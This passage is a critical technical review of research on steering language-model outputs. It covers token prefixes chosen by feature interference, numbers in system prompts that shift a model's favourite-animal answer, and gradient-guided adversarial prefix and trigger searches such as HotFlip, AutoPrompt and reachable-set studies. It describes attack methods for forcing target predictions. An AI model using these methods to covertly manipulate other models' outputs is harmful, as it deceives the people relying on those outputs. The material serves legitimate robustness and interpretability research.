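| Emotions | 51.51 | 44.90 | 40.63 | 40.40 |
| Colours | 76.85 | 19.08 | 17.88 | 18.44 |
| Times | 78.28 | 36.87 | 36.68 | 37.71 |

For places, high-interference tokens succeeded 3.73 percentage points more often than random ones, so in a thousand trials a place name would enter the top 30 about 282 times instead of 245. Inserting place names directly had an advantage of 12.75 points, so the high-interference tokens achieved a bit less than a third of that effect. This is one of the better results. For colours, high-interference tokens had an advantage of 0.64 points, compared with 58 for direct insertion.

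The researchers present places, numbers and science words in the main text because high-interference tokens worked most consistently for these three types. The next table shows the difference in points between high-interference and random tokens for the other five types. An asterisk marks high-interference results that the researchers label significant.

| Type of word | Pythia-70M | GPT-2-Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
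|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −3.29 | +2.31* | +2.34* | +0.32 | +2.29* |
| Animals | −1.34 | −3.39 | +1.87* | +2.55* | +1.37* |
| Emotions | +5.45* | +3.06* | −1.43 | +0.35 | +4.50* |
| Colours | −3.91 | −1.36 | +1.04 | −2.09 | +0.64 |
| Times | +4.00* | +10.13* | −0.37 | +1.48* | −0.84 |

High-interference tokens did better than random ones in 29 of 40 comparisons (eight types on each of five models), and the researchers mark the difference as significant in 23. The average advantage was 1.2 points. Direct insertion beat random tokens by about 30 points on average, or 25 times as much.

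For high-interference tokens, the asterisks seem to mark only significant gains. If so, the count of "23 of 40" leaves out the cases in which these tokens did significantly worse than random ones. For animals, a gain of 1.37 points in Llama-3.1-70B has an asterisk, but a loss of 3.39 points in GPT-2-Small does not. Unless the two models had very different numbers of trials, the larger loss should have been significant too. None of the other losses has an asterisk either, including the loss of 3.91 points for colours in Pythia-70M.

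Some evidence does point to interference itself. For the five types in the table above, high-interference tokens beat random ones by 1.0 points on average and low-interference tokens beat them by only 0.2, in the order the mechanism predicts. However, the difference is small, and the way the researchers removed shared tokens left a high-interference set that may not be typical.

### Colours, animals and Gemma

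The method failed most clearly on colours. High-interference tokens did worse than random ones in three of the five models, and their gains in the other two were not significant. Colour words themselves did have an effect. In Pythia-70M, inserting them raised the success rate to 97%, compared with 22% for random tokens and 18% for high-interference ones. So colours could have entered the list far more often than they did with the selected tokens. Perhaps few features with a different meaning overlap strongly with the colour features, and the tokens collected from them are a poor sample. Whatever the reason, an attacker can't assume that a usable prefix exists for every kind of target.

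The strangest result came from Gemma-2-9B, where naming animals was less likely to bring an animal into the top 30 than inserting random tokens. Direct insertion succeeded in 26.09% of trials and random tokens in 38.47%. High-interference tokens did best, at 41.02%.

The success rate may be a bad measure of promotion in Gemma, so the higher rate for unrelated text doesn't establish that it promotes animals better than their names do. Suppose that 25 of Gemma's top 30 predictions are already animals, which is plausible after a sentence like "In the dense jungle, we could hear the roar of a wild". Naming animals would then mostly strengthen those 25 and leave few openings for new ones, whereas random text disturbs the order near the bottom of the list, so an animal ranked 35th can enter it. This could also explain why direct insertion succeeded in only 22.57% of trials for colours in Gemma.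 But Llama-3.1-70B should also rank most colours highly after a suitable sentence, and direct insertion still succeeded there in 76.85% of trials, so this can't be the full explanation. Comparing the total probability of all animal tokens before and after each insertion would show which kind of text promotes animals more.

### Do the prefixes transfer?

*Signal in the Noise* states on its conference poster that superposition "is NOT random" and that polysemantic features transfer across architectures and training regimes. The main evidence is that tokens chosen from the features of two small models affected three larger ones.

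In the larger models, high-interference tokens beat random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. For places, numbers and science words, all nine comparisons were positive, with an average gain of about 2.4 points. The three models received tokens from the same pooled sets, so the comparisons can't be treated as 24 independent coin tosses, which would give 20 or more heads less than once in a thousand times. It is safer to average the three models for each type of word, which gives a positive result for seven of the eight types, all except colours. Eight coin tosses give seven or more heads about 3.5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence for a small effect.

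In the small models, by contrast, high-interference tokens beat random ones in only 9 of the 16 comparisons, and in Pythia-70M they lost for people, animals and colours. This is odd because each small model received tokens chosen from its own features. If overlapping features caused the effect, it should be most reliable in the models where the overlap was measured. A prefix that works better in an unmeasured model than in the one it came from may work for another reason, such as how common its tokens are or what kind of text they suggest.

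The first version of the study reported larger effects. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues drew 100 combinations of ten tokens, put each combination before the sentence, and counted how often a target word entered the top ten predictions. They tested only places and the pair "hate" and "love".

| Target and model | Direct insertion | High interference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.62% | 27.64% | 20.33% |
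| Places, Gemma-2-9B | 39.21% | 26.68% | 15.45% |
| Hate and love, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.08% | 11.24% | 5.70% |
| Hate and love, Gemma-2-9B | 50.79% | 12.27% | 7.02% |

The average advantage over random tokens was 7.3 points, nearly five times the later figure for larger models. One likely reason is that in the first version the researchers used only the high-interference tokens that both small models shared, while in the later version they pooled the two models' sets. For places, Pythia-70M had 1,309 high-interference tokens and GPT-2-Small had 932, with 193 in common. Tokens with high interference in both models may well be more effective, which would support the idea of a shared structure. The two versions also used different targets and list lengths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

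Gong and colleagues observed that high-interference tokens were often line breaks and similar punctuation. All language models learn from documents in which a line break separates a heading from a paragraph or one list entry from the next. A prefix full of line breaks can therefore change what kind of document a model is likely to continue, and two models could react alike because they have both learned how documents are laid out. If the high-interference set contains most of these tokens, the random set contains fewer of them. There are too few different line-break tokens to compare high-interference ones with low-interference ones, but the researchers could remove all punctuation from every set and repeat the test.

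### Gradient steering in a larger model

The researchers computed token gradients in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from five texts that activate a single high-interference feature in the small models, then used those gradients to steer the model. This brought relevant tokens into the top ten in more than 95% of cases. Some of the changes were large enough to matter for the model's answer. The probability of "love" rose by 0.457 after "His body language suggests he secretly", and the probability of "Paul" rose by 0.261 after "Nobody expected the mysterious package to be from". Finding a highly effective vector took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

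Gong and colleagues call this a black-box intervention, meaning one that doesn't need access to the model's internals. It doesn't need an SAE for Llama, but it does need Llama's weights to compute the gradients and add the vector to the activations. Only the choice of texts transfers from the small models, not the vector itself.

Even that choice may matter little, because gradient steering barely depended on interference in the small models. Texts with no special overlap might do almost as well in Llama. The 95% would be evidence of transfer only if it exceeded the rate for randomly chosen texts after an equally long search. The steering strengths were also high. The researchers cut them to a quarter before testing the vectors on other tasks because they expected the full strength to impair the model.

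### Pairs that recur across models

The researchers also looked for particular pairs of features that overlap in several models. They report that data types overlap with places in all five models, and that numerical values overlap with expressions of emotion in Pythia-70M, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They also report that medical and cellular biology overlaps with patterns of punctuation in every model except the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

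They located these pairs in the small models with SAEs. In the larger ones, they estimated the layer by comparing activations with those for a short neutral text such as "In the weekend". The comparison shows where the model reacts to the tokens but doesn't measure the angle between two feature directions. The layers also vary a lot. The pair of biology and punctuation is in the first layer of Pythia-70M but in layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Early layers mostly deal with the current word and late ones with the next, so the overlap probably doesn't have the same cause in both places.

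Gong and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features are unstable, that each steering test used one feature in one layer, and that they measured only next-token predictions. They call the check on larger models "coarse" and leave effects on realistic tasks to future work, though the poster is worded much more confidently.

### Do models share features at all?

A prefix can transfer to a second model through overlapping features only if that model has both features and they overlap there too. Most of the outside evidence concerns the first condition.

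In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four used the same list of features. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces, averaged 0.803 for the shared SAE and 0.831 for separate SAEs. Most features were active about equally often in all four models, and descriptions written for one model also fitted the others. *Semantic Convergence*, a 2025 study, also found that SAE features remained similar in models of different sizes.

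Training the shared SAE rewards agreement, since features from one model have to help reconstruct the activations of the others. Ognev and colleagues therefore showed that the models can share a list of features, which is a weaker result than showing that they would develop the same list independently. When the researchers trained SAEs separately and matched the features afterwards, the correlations between models were little more than half as high.

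For the second condition, the angles between features matter, and angles can agree even if the directions themselves don't. Suppose one model's activations are a rotated copy of another's. If $R$ is the rotation, then

$$\cos(Ru, Rv) = \cos(u, v)$$

for any two directions $u$ and $v$. A steering vector from the first model would be useless in the second until someone rotated it, but every interference value would be the same. A text prefix wouldn't need any adjustment.

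*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026) reports almost exactly this for nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random starting points. An SAE trained on one copy failed on the others, usually doing worse than a constant guess. After the best-fitting rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. However, random noise with the same mean and correlations as the activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, which weakens what would otherwise be strong support for shared interference. A good score after rotation could mean only that the copies have similar overall statistics, not that they have the same features at the same angles.

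McCann also found that the decoder columns of different copies matched closely without any rotation, with cosine similarities above 0.9. If the copies differed by a random rotation, the best match among some ten thousand columns would be only around 0.2 in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. SAEs that all started from the same random values and changed little during training could produce similarities above 0.9, regardless of what the models had learned.

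Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, measured angles directly, though between tokens rather than features. They took 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair in each model, and correlated the results between models. The correlations were mostly high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, though for the larger Llama 3 models this was true only of the unembeddings, not the input embeddings. Within the Gemma 2 family, they were low. A shared layout in the unembedding could help a prefix transfer between models, but the study did not compare models from different families, so the results don't show whether GPT-2 and Llama overlap in the same places.

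### Evidence against broad agreement

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the evidence for the hypothesis results from how researchers measure similarity. The hypothesis, which many researchers believe, is that models converge on similar representations as they grow. Common measures give wide networks a positive score even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. This favours deep models because more layers give more chances of a high score, just as the best of 16 prefixes looks better than the best of four.

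Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling one model's inputs, so that any remaining similarity had to be accidental, and measuring how high the scores still went. After the correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close.

This is a mixed result for the claim that prefixes transfer between models. Overlap between two features is local, so the loss of global similarity does little to weaken the claim. But the models still agree only about which inputs are neighbours, and those inputs are likely to have related meanings. The hypothesis depends on agreement about *unrelated* features, where we would least expect it.

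Models can also resemble each other for reasons other than learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reported an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained models on a common index, and only 0.612 between trained ones. Part of the resemblance between transformers therefore comes from their shared design. Because untrained networks haven't learned any associations, a high score on such an index is weak evidence that data types overlap with places in two trained models.

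Whether interference should recur depends on whether it is accidental or reflects an association in the data. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls these two kinds incidental and structural. A note from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread treats interference weights as essentially noise, which fits the incidental kind better. In toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, attacks rarely carried over unless the data were strongly correlated, which suggests that structural interference is the kind that recurs.

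The four models in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also seem to have more in common where the data associate concepts with each other. Concepts on the same topic formed clear clusters in three of the models, while true synonyms did so in only one, a Mistral model. Words on the same topic often occur together, whereas a writer usually picks one synonym or the other. So the models seem to share a record of which words occur together more than an understanding of meaning.

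If this is right, the overlaps that transfer are mostly the ones that reflect an association in the training text, however faint. The shared SAE makes this possible to check, because column $i$ of each decoder is one model's direction for the same feature. Anyone with the four decoders could compute the cosine similarity of features $i$ and $j$ in each model and see whether the values agree. The most useful pairs to test would be features that never occur together in the training text. If their overlaps agree across all four models more often than chance would predict, the models also share overlaps that don't come from associations in the text.

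## Number tokens that raise the probability of unrelated words

In the prefix examples from Gong and colleagues, the target's probability rose by about one percentage point at most. An instruction about a number can have a much larger effect. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, that it loved the number 23, then asked for its favourite animal. The instruction raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. With the number 087, "owl" rose from 1% into the five most likely answers. The size of this gain is unclear, because the fifth most likely token can have a probability anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 20%. The method worked for 12 of the 18 animals tested, and the failures included bulls, dogs and lions.

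The sentence about the number was in the system prompt, which comes before the user's question, so it is a prefix. Unlike "(placement from placement)", it is an instruction to have a preference, though not for an animal.

The idea came from subliminal learning, in which a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a copy of the model trained on those lists starts to prefer owls too. According to Anthropic, this happens even after researchers filter out every explicit reference to the trait.

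### Finding the numbers

Zur and colleagues looked for a suitable number by running the test backwards:

1. Tell the model that it loves owls, and ask for its favourite animal. The most likely answer is "owl".
2. Look further down the list of logits for the number tokens with the highest scores. One of them is "087".
3. Start again without the owls. Tell the model that it loves 087, ask the same question, and read off the probability of "owl".

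Two tokens are called entangled if their meanings are unrelated but their probabilities rise together. Step 2 picks the highest-scoring of many numbers, which guarantees a high score in that step. Step 3 measures the opposite direction with a different prompt, so selection bias can't easily explain the jump for "cat".

### Overlap in the unembedding

Zur and colleagues propose that the effect comes from the unembedding, whose columns have to overlap because a model has far more tokens than dimensions, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. If the columns for "owl" and "087" overlap, a state that makes one more likely also makes the other slightly more likely. This is similar to interference between features in middle layers, but the overlap occurs at the last step.

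Suppose that all columns have length one and that the instruction adds the number's column $u_n$ to the last state with strength $c$. The logits of the number and the animal then change by

$$\Delta z_n = c, \qquad \Delta z_a = c \cos(u_a, u_n)$$

One objection is that random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64, so the number's logit would rise about 64 times as much as the animal's. Raising the animal's probability from 1% to 90% takes a logit increase of about 6.8 if the competing logits stay the same. The logit of "23" would then rise by about 435, so the model would answer "23" when asked for its favourite animal.

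The overlap would have to be much larger for "cat" to reach a probability of 90%. If "23" started with a probability of one in a billion (an invented value), the cosine similarity would need to be at least about 0.36. Overlap at the last step could more easily explain a small gain, such as from 1% to 2%.

Training seems to put the columns of related words close together. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that the closest columns to "seven" included "eight", "nine" and "six", and that those closest to "owl" included "eagle". For a digit, 36 of the 40 closest columns belonged to other number tokens, so the column for "owl" is unlikely to be close to the one for "087".

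Madl also provides the best evidence that overlap in the unembedding can matter. A model trained on another model's predictions, with a chosen word hidden from the training signal, still came to predict that word with an average probability of 0.51. Removing the overlap between the word's column and its closest neighbours cut this to less than 0.001, while removing randomly chosen directions had no effect. But the neighbours mostly had related meanings, and this was a training experiment, so prompting may work differently. For example, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, although numbers in a prompt do affect that model's choice of animal.

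### Are particular numbers special?

If 087 and "owl" have a special link, an instruction to love owls should raise the logit of 087 more than those of other numbers. An independent researcher's small, one-night test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct suggests that the differences between numbers are minor. The researcher took published logits for ten animals and compared each number's logit with its value under a neutral prompt. All the numbers rose by about 9 for peacocks, while for octopuses they all fell by at least 0.06. The change depended mainly on the animal, and the supposedly entangled numbers were just those at the upper end of the spread.

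The researcher also applied the unembedding to the states after each layer, to see where the tokens' logits rose. The animal's logit grew steadily compared with its value under the neutral prompt, but the logits of each animal's five most entangled numbers hardly changed. For this part of the test, the researcher assumed that the same numbers would be entangled in different sizes of Llama, which may be wrong.

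With about a thousand numbers, some will score well above average by chance, so a high score in step 2 is weak evidence of a special link. The rest of the evidence has to come from step 3, by comparing the effect of 087 on "owl" with the effect of other numbers in the same sentence.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested many more animals but used a different comparison. They ran step 3 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 56 animals and computed

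$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{animal} \mid \text{"you love } n\text{"})}{P(\text{animal} \mid \text{no instruction})}$$

The highest ratio among the numbers tried for each animal was above 1 for 52 animals and above 10 for 35. Eagles became 500 times as likely and owls 156 times, but dogs fell to a tenth of their original probability. Cats, the most striking success in Qwen, became only 1.5 times as likely, so a good result in one model may not carry over to another.

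A ratio of 500 is possible only if the animal started below 0.2%, so it says little about whether the model would give that answer. Chauhan and Shah therefore recommend the absolute change in probability, which was positive for 41 animals. (A ratio above 1 and a positive change are the same condition, so some other difference between the two counts must explain why they don't match.)

They also found that less likely animals had higher ratios, and they attribute most of this pattern to arithmetic. The logarithm of the ratio is $q - b$, where $b$ is the log-probability without the instruction and $q$ is the log-probability with it. Plotting $q - b$ against $b$ gives a slope of −1 if the two probabilities are unrelated, and a slope of 0 if the instruction multiplies every animal's probability by the same factor. The measured slope was −0.545, so an animal that was ten times as likely as another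 without the instruction was only about $10^{1 - 0.545} \approx 2.85$ times as likely with it.

So the instruction narrowed the gaps between the animals' probabilities, raising those of rare answers and lowering those of common ones such as dogs. Any unusual instruction might do that, whichever number it contained. Comparing the results with those from no instruction can't rule this out, and taking the best of several numbers makes the gains look larger. Chauhan and Shah suggest a further control, a neutral sentence such as "the number is n", to test whether the word "love" matters.

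### The same columns without the effect

The study's most informative comparison is between a base model, trained only to continue text, and its instruction-tuned version, which was also trained to follow requests. Their unembeddings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.979, but the ratio was above 1 for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-tuned version and only 1 of 20 in the base model.

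Overlapping columns alone are therefore not enough to produce the effect, though they could still contribute to it. A base model may treat "you love 087" as odd text with no bearing on the question. Little information about the number would then reach the last position, so the overlap would have little effect. Chauhan and Shah consider this possible and call their own account of the effect's origin suggestive.

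The earlier report *The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025) compared overlap with effect size across the 56 animals and found a correlation of only 0.069. This is a poor test of the explanation because it used selected pairs and measured effect size by the ratio, so differences in the animals' starting probabilities could hide the influence of the columns.

### Links the model may have learned

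Some pairs may be less arbitrary than they look. Chauhan and Shah take the pair 747 and eagles from Zur and colleagues, and texts about aviation may well mention both Boeing 747s and eagles, since both fly. The snowy owl is on plate 121 of a famous book of American birds from 1827, and some chatbots connect 121 with owls when asked, though the number seems to have little effect in a prompt. Someone has also proposed that 087 is "OWL" spelled in digits. Nobody has offered an explanation for 23 and cats, and, as with Beethoven and frustration, such explanations are easy to invent after the fact.

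If the link is learned, it might belong to the number itself and survive a change in how the number is written. *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, tested this. An ordinary decimal number raised the probability of the favourite animal from 1% to 93%. The probability still reached 75% with the number in Roman numerals, 71% in Chinese and 34% in Thai.

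The effect therefore doesn't depend on one particular input token. This is consistent with a learned association with the number, but overlap in the unembedding could also explain it. The model might map the Roman numeral XXIII to 23, move its final hidden state towards the unembedding column for the token "23", and so raise the probability of tokens whose columns overlap with that one. The fall to 34% for Thai numerals could mean that the model processes them less reliably, or that the written form matters somewhat.

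### Vector similarity in a larger model

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested the proposed explanation most directly, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its 70-billion-parameter counterpart. The test used 18 animals and all 1,110 numbers of one to three digits, including those with leading zeros. Each number is a single token in Llama. In every trial, Velmurugan asked for the model's favourite animal and began the answer with "My favorite animal is the".

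The test covered every number instead of a selected few, so it shows how well the search in step 2 works. For each animal, Velmurugan correlated each number's log-probability under the animal instruction with the animal's log-probability under that number's instruction. The average correlation was 0.109 in the 8B model and 0.085 in the 70B model, a difference that could be due to chance.

These correlations are low. If both log-probabilities follow a normal distribution, the top number out of 1,110 is about 3.3 standard deviations above average in step 2. With a correlation of 0.109, its expected effect on the animal is only 0.36 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 64% of the numbers. An attacker would do better to try all the numbers directly. But a few pairs can be strong even when the correlation across all numbers is low, so the result is compatible with a jump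 like the one for "cat".

Velmurugan then correlated the animal's log-probability with the cosine similarity between the animal's and the number's unembedding columns:

| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation using the animal's own column | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Advantage over the other animals' columns | 0.155 | 0.046 |

In the 8B model, similarity between columns predicted a number's effect better than the search in step 2 did. This gives some support to the output-layer explanation, although a correlation of 0.188 accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation. In the 70B model, the correlation accounts for about 1.2%. The correlation fell for 14 of the 18 animals, and the 95% confidence interval for the average decrease was 0.035 to 0.127.

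The decline looks worse in the second row, which shows how much better an animal's own column predicted its log-probability than the columns of the other 17 animals did. Subtracting this row from the first gives the correlation for another animal's column, which is 0.033 in the 8B model and 0.062 in the 70B model. More than half of the correlation in the larger model is therefore not specific to the animal. Some numbers seem to lie closer to animal words in general, but this can't explain why a number would raise the probability of owls more than that of eagles.

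### Swapping states between two prompts

Velmurugan also examined where in the model a number starts to determine the answer, using 256 three-digit numbers in 128 pairs. Suppose one prompt, the donor, tells the model that it loves 412, and another, the recipient, tells it that it loves 087. The experimenter runs both prompts, copies the donor's state at the last position into the recipient's run at a chosen depth, and lets that run finish with all other positions unchanged.

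To see which number the answer follows, Velmurugan fitted the equation

$$z_{\text{swapped}} = \alpha + \beta\, z_{\text{donor}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{recipient}}$$

where each $z$ is an animal's logit minus the average logit of the other animals. If the copied state makes no difference, $\beta$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 1. If it fully determines the answer, the values are reversed.

| Depth of the swap | 8B, donor (β) | 8B, recipient (γ) | 70B, donor (β) | 70B, recipient (γ) |
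|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.943 | 0.773 | 0.189 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
| about 90% | 0.780 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.061 |
| about 97% | 0.974 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

Halfway through the 70B model, attention has already moved most of the number's influence to the last position, whereas halfway through the 8B model it has moved hardly any. This difference held for all 18 animals. With exactly eight layers remaining in each model, $\beta$ was 0.592 in the 8B model and 0.948 in the 70B model, so the larger model having more layers left to process the copied state does not fully explain the difference.

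Velmurugan argues that if similarity between columns were the whole explanation, similarity should not become a worse predictor while the copied state gains control earlier. This argument is not very strong, since the two could change independently. Whatever the cause, a number's influence has to reach the last position before the model answers, so $\beta$ must approach 1 near the end. That the influence arrives earlier doesn't show what it consists of.

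In a third measurement, Velmurugan applied the unembedding to the last position's state after each layer and checked how well the resulting animal scores matched the final effect of each number. In the 70B model, the match reached half its final strength only 74% of the way through the layers, well after the copied state had gained control. If the number's column had simply arrived and overlapped with the animal's, the match should have appeared when the copied state gained control. The delay suggests that later layers turn information about the number into a preference for an animal. However, middle layers may represent numbers differently from the final layer, in which case the unembedding could miss an overlap that appears later.

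### Numbers that span several tokens

The results for Llama depend on each number being a single token. The two small Qwen models that Velmurugan tested, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, split numbers into digits. In these models, the log-probability of "087" is the sum of the log-probabilities of "0", of "8" after "0", and of "7" after "08".

Researchers often divide such a sum by the number of tokens so that long answers don't look worse than short ones, but here that creates an artefact. Suppose the first digit has a log-probability of −15, because the model gives most of the probability to animal words, and each further digit has −2. A one-digit number then averages −15 per token and a three-digit number −6.3, although the longer number is less likely as a whole. If longer numbers also raise the animal's probability, the averages will rise and fall with that probability even when no particular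 number is linked to the animal.

Velmurugan found this in both models. The table gives the correlation between the number's score under the animal instruction and the animal's score under the number instruction.

| How the number is scored | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers, all digits | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| Three-digit numbers, first digit only | +0.024 | +0.021 |
| All lengths, sum over digits | −0.098 | −0.162 |
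| All lengths, average per digit | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| Average per digit, adjusted for length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

The correlation of 0.233 disappears among numbers of the same length, though it would otherwise suggest stronger entanglement than in either Llama model. With correct scoring, these Qwen models show no sign that numbers and animal names raise each other's probability.

These models are much smaller than the Qwen model that Zur and colleagues used, so results from them can't refute the jump from 1% to 90%. But if Qwen-2.5 also splits numbers into single digits, neither "23" nor "087" has its own column in the unembedding. The proposed explanation would then have to account for how the columns for single digits could link 23 to cats without also linking every other number that contains a 2 and a 3 to cats.

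### Behaviour and cause

There is good evidence that a sentence about a number can change which animal an instruction-tuned model names, since this happens in both Qwen and Llama models. For "cat" in Qwen, the change was large enough to alter the model's most likely answer. There is only weak evidence that numbers found through the logits work much better than other numbers, and the output-layer explanation accounts for little of the variation between numbers, especially in the 70B model.

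A direct test of that explanation would use a model where the number is a single token and remove the component along the number's column from the last state before the unembedding. If the animal's probability stays higher, the animal's overlap with the number's column isn't the cause. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction would show how much of any change comes from disturbing the state.

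## Prefixes found by automatic search, and how far they can push a prediction

Researchers who choose a prefix by its features need a theory of why it should work. An automatic search needs none. It tries many token sequences and keeps the one that gives the target the highest probability, whatever the reason. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the target token and $u$ a prefix of $k$ tokens, the search looks for

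$$u^* = \arg\max_{u} P(y \mid u, x)$$

Finding effective prefixes is difficult because there are so many candidates. Falcon, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{48}$ prefixes of ten tokens. A search can run the model on only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs a fast way to guess which ones are worth trying.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

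The usual method goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that reads news articles letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved an article about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95%). To find such changes, *HotFlip* computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to its input. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and estimates the effect of every single-letter change at once, whereas a brute-force search would run the classifier once for every possible change.

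For a prefix, the same estimate uses token embeddings. If a search replaces a token with embedding $e_{\text{old}}$ by one with embedding $e_{\text{new}}$, the target's log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log P(y) \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{\text{old}}} \log P(y \mid u, x)$$

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, the gradient is (2, −1), and the new embedding differs from the old one by (0.5, −0.5). The estimated gain is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which would make the target about 4.5 times as likely. The formula is a linear approximation around the current token's embedding, and the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart, so the estimate for any particular swap can be badly wrong. It is best used to make a shortlist of swaps.

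The gradient here measures how changing an embedding affects the target's probability, whereas the token gradients of Gong and colleagues measure the effect on an activation inside the model.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words in film reviews. When they required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one, one or two swaps changed the classifier's prediction on only 2% of the reviews. A prefix doesn't need this restriction because it leaves the original text unchanged.

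Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used that freedom to look for a single prefix that works in front of any input. They started with a repeated word such as "the" and swapped tokens to reduce the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the wanted answer $\tilde{y}$ over many inputs $x$:

$$\arg\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(u, x))\big]$$

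where $f$ is the model. For a classifier of film reviews, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". With these words in front, the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word could lower it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express an opinion, and they measured the effect on reviews that the search had not used, so it isn't just selection bias.

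Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, brought the method to language models that fill in a blank, including BERT. At each step, their search does the following:

1. Estimate the gain from every token in the vocabulary at one position.
2. Shortlist the tokens with the highest estimates, between 10 and 100 of them in most experiments.
3. Run the model with each shortlisted token and keep the best.

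The search looked for prompts that would make BERT name the kind of music a person plays. For the musician Hall Overton, the resulting prompt was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto", followed by a blank for BERT to fill in. BERT ranked the correct genre first for 55.4% of musicians with the searched prompts, compared with 0.75% with the handwritten "plays ... music". Across 41 kinds of fact, it ranked the correct answer first 43.3% of the time with searched prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones.

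These tokens follow the person's name, so they are not prefixes, but the search works the same way for a prefix. It will use related words whenever they help, so its results are less arbitrary than they look. For example, "Alto" is a musical term, and the prompt for an athlete's position contained "striker" and "baseman". Shin and colleagues did not let the search use proper nouns or the answers in their training data, because it could otherwise have put common answers straight into the prompt.

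### Which words can a short prefix put first?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked how much a prefix can achieve at all. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system such as an autopilot. For a prompt $x$ and a maximum prefix length $k$, the reachable set of next tokens is

$$R^k(x) = \{\, y : \text{some prefix of at most } k \text{ tokens makes } y \text{ the most likely next token} \,\}$$

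This is a much stricter test than entering the top ten.

The prompts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Bhargava and colleagues tried prefixes of increasing length and stopped at the first success. For prefixes of up to three tokens, they added one token at a time to the front, testing the whole vocabulary each time. For lengths of 4, 6, 8 and 10, they used a later variant of AutoPrompt's search. The table shows how often they found a prefix of at most ten tokens that made the target the most likely next token.

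| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that comes next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the easiest test, because models are trained to predict text like Wikipedia and often already rank the article's real next token at or near the top. The second row is more informative about steering, since it includes continuations that are possible but not especially likely under the model. It covers only 25 different passages, and only 10 for Falcon-40b, so the results could depend on which passages the researchers drew.

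The targets in the third row are random, and most make no sense after the prompt. The search still made 286 of the 616 the most likely next token, sometimes with a prefix of four tokens or fewer, and some of these targets had been among the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. Among the targets it reached, a token's original rank hardly predicted how long a prefix it needed. The abstract's claim that short prefixes can turn the least likely tokens into the most likely ones holds for some tokens, but the search failed for more than half of the random targets.

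Each token added to the prefix reduced the share of unreached targets by a roughly constant factor, at least up to ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues for longer prefixes.

The published algorithms search the whole vocabulary, including the target itself. Because of contextual entrainment, some of the successful prefixes may contain the word they promote. The percentages therefore count both prefixes that contain the target and prefixes with no evident link to it, so the percentage for unlinked prefixes alone must be the same or lower. Banning the target and closely related words from the prefix would show how large the difference is. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) set a similar restriction for human users, who had five attempts to make a model output a given headline and could not use any word that appeared only in that headline.

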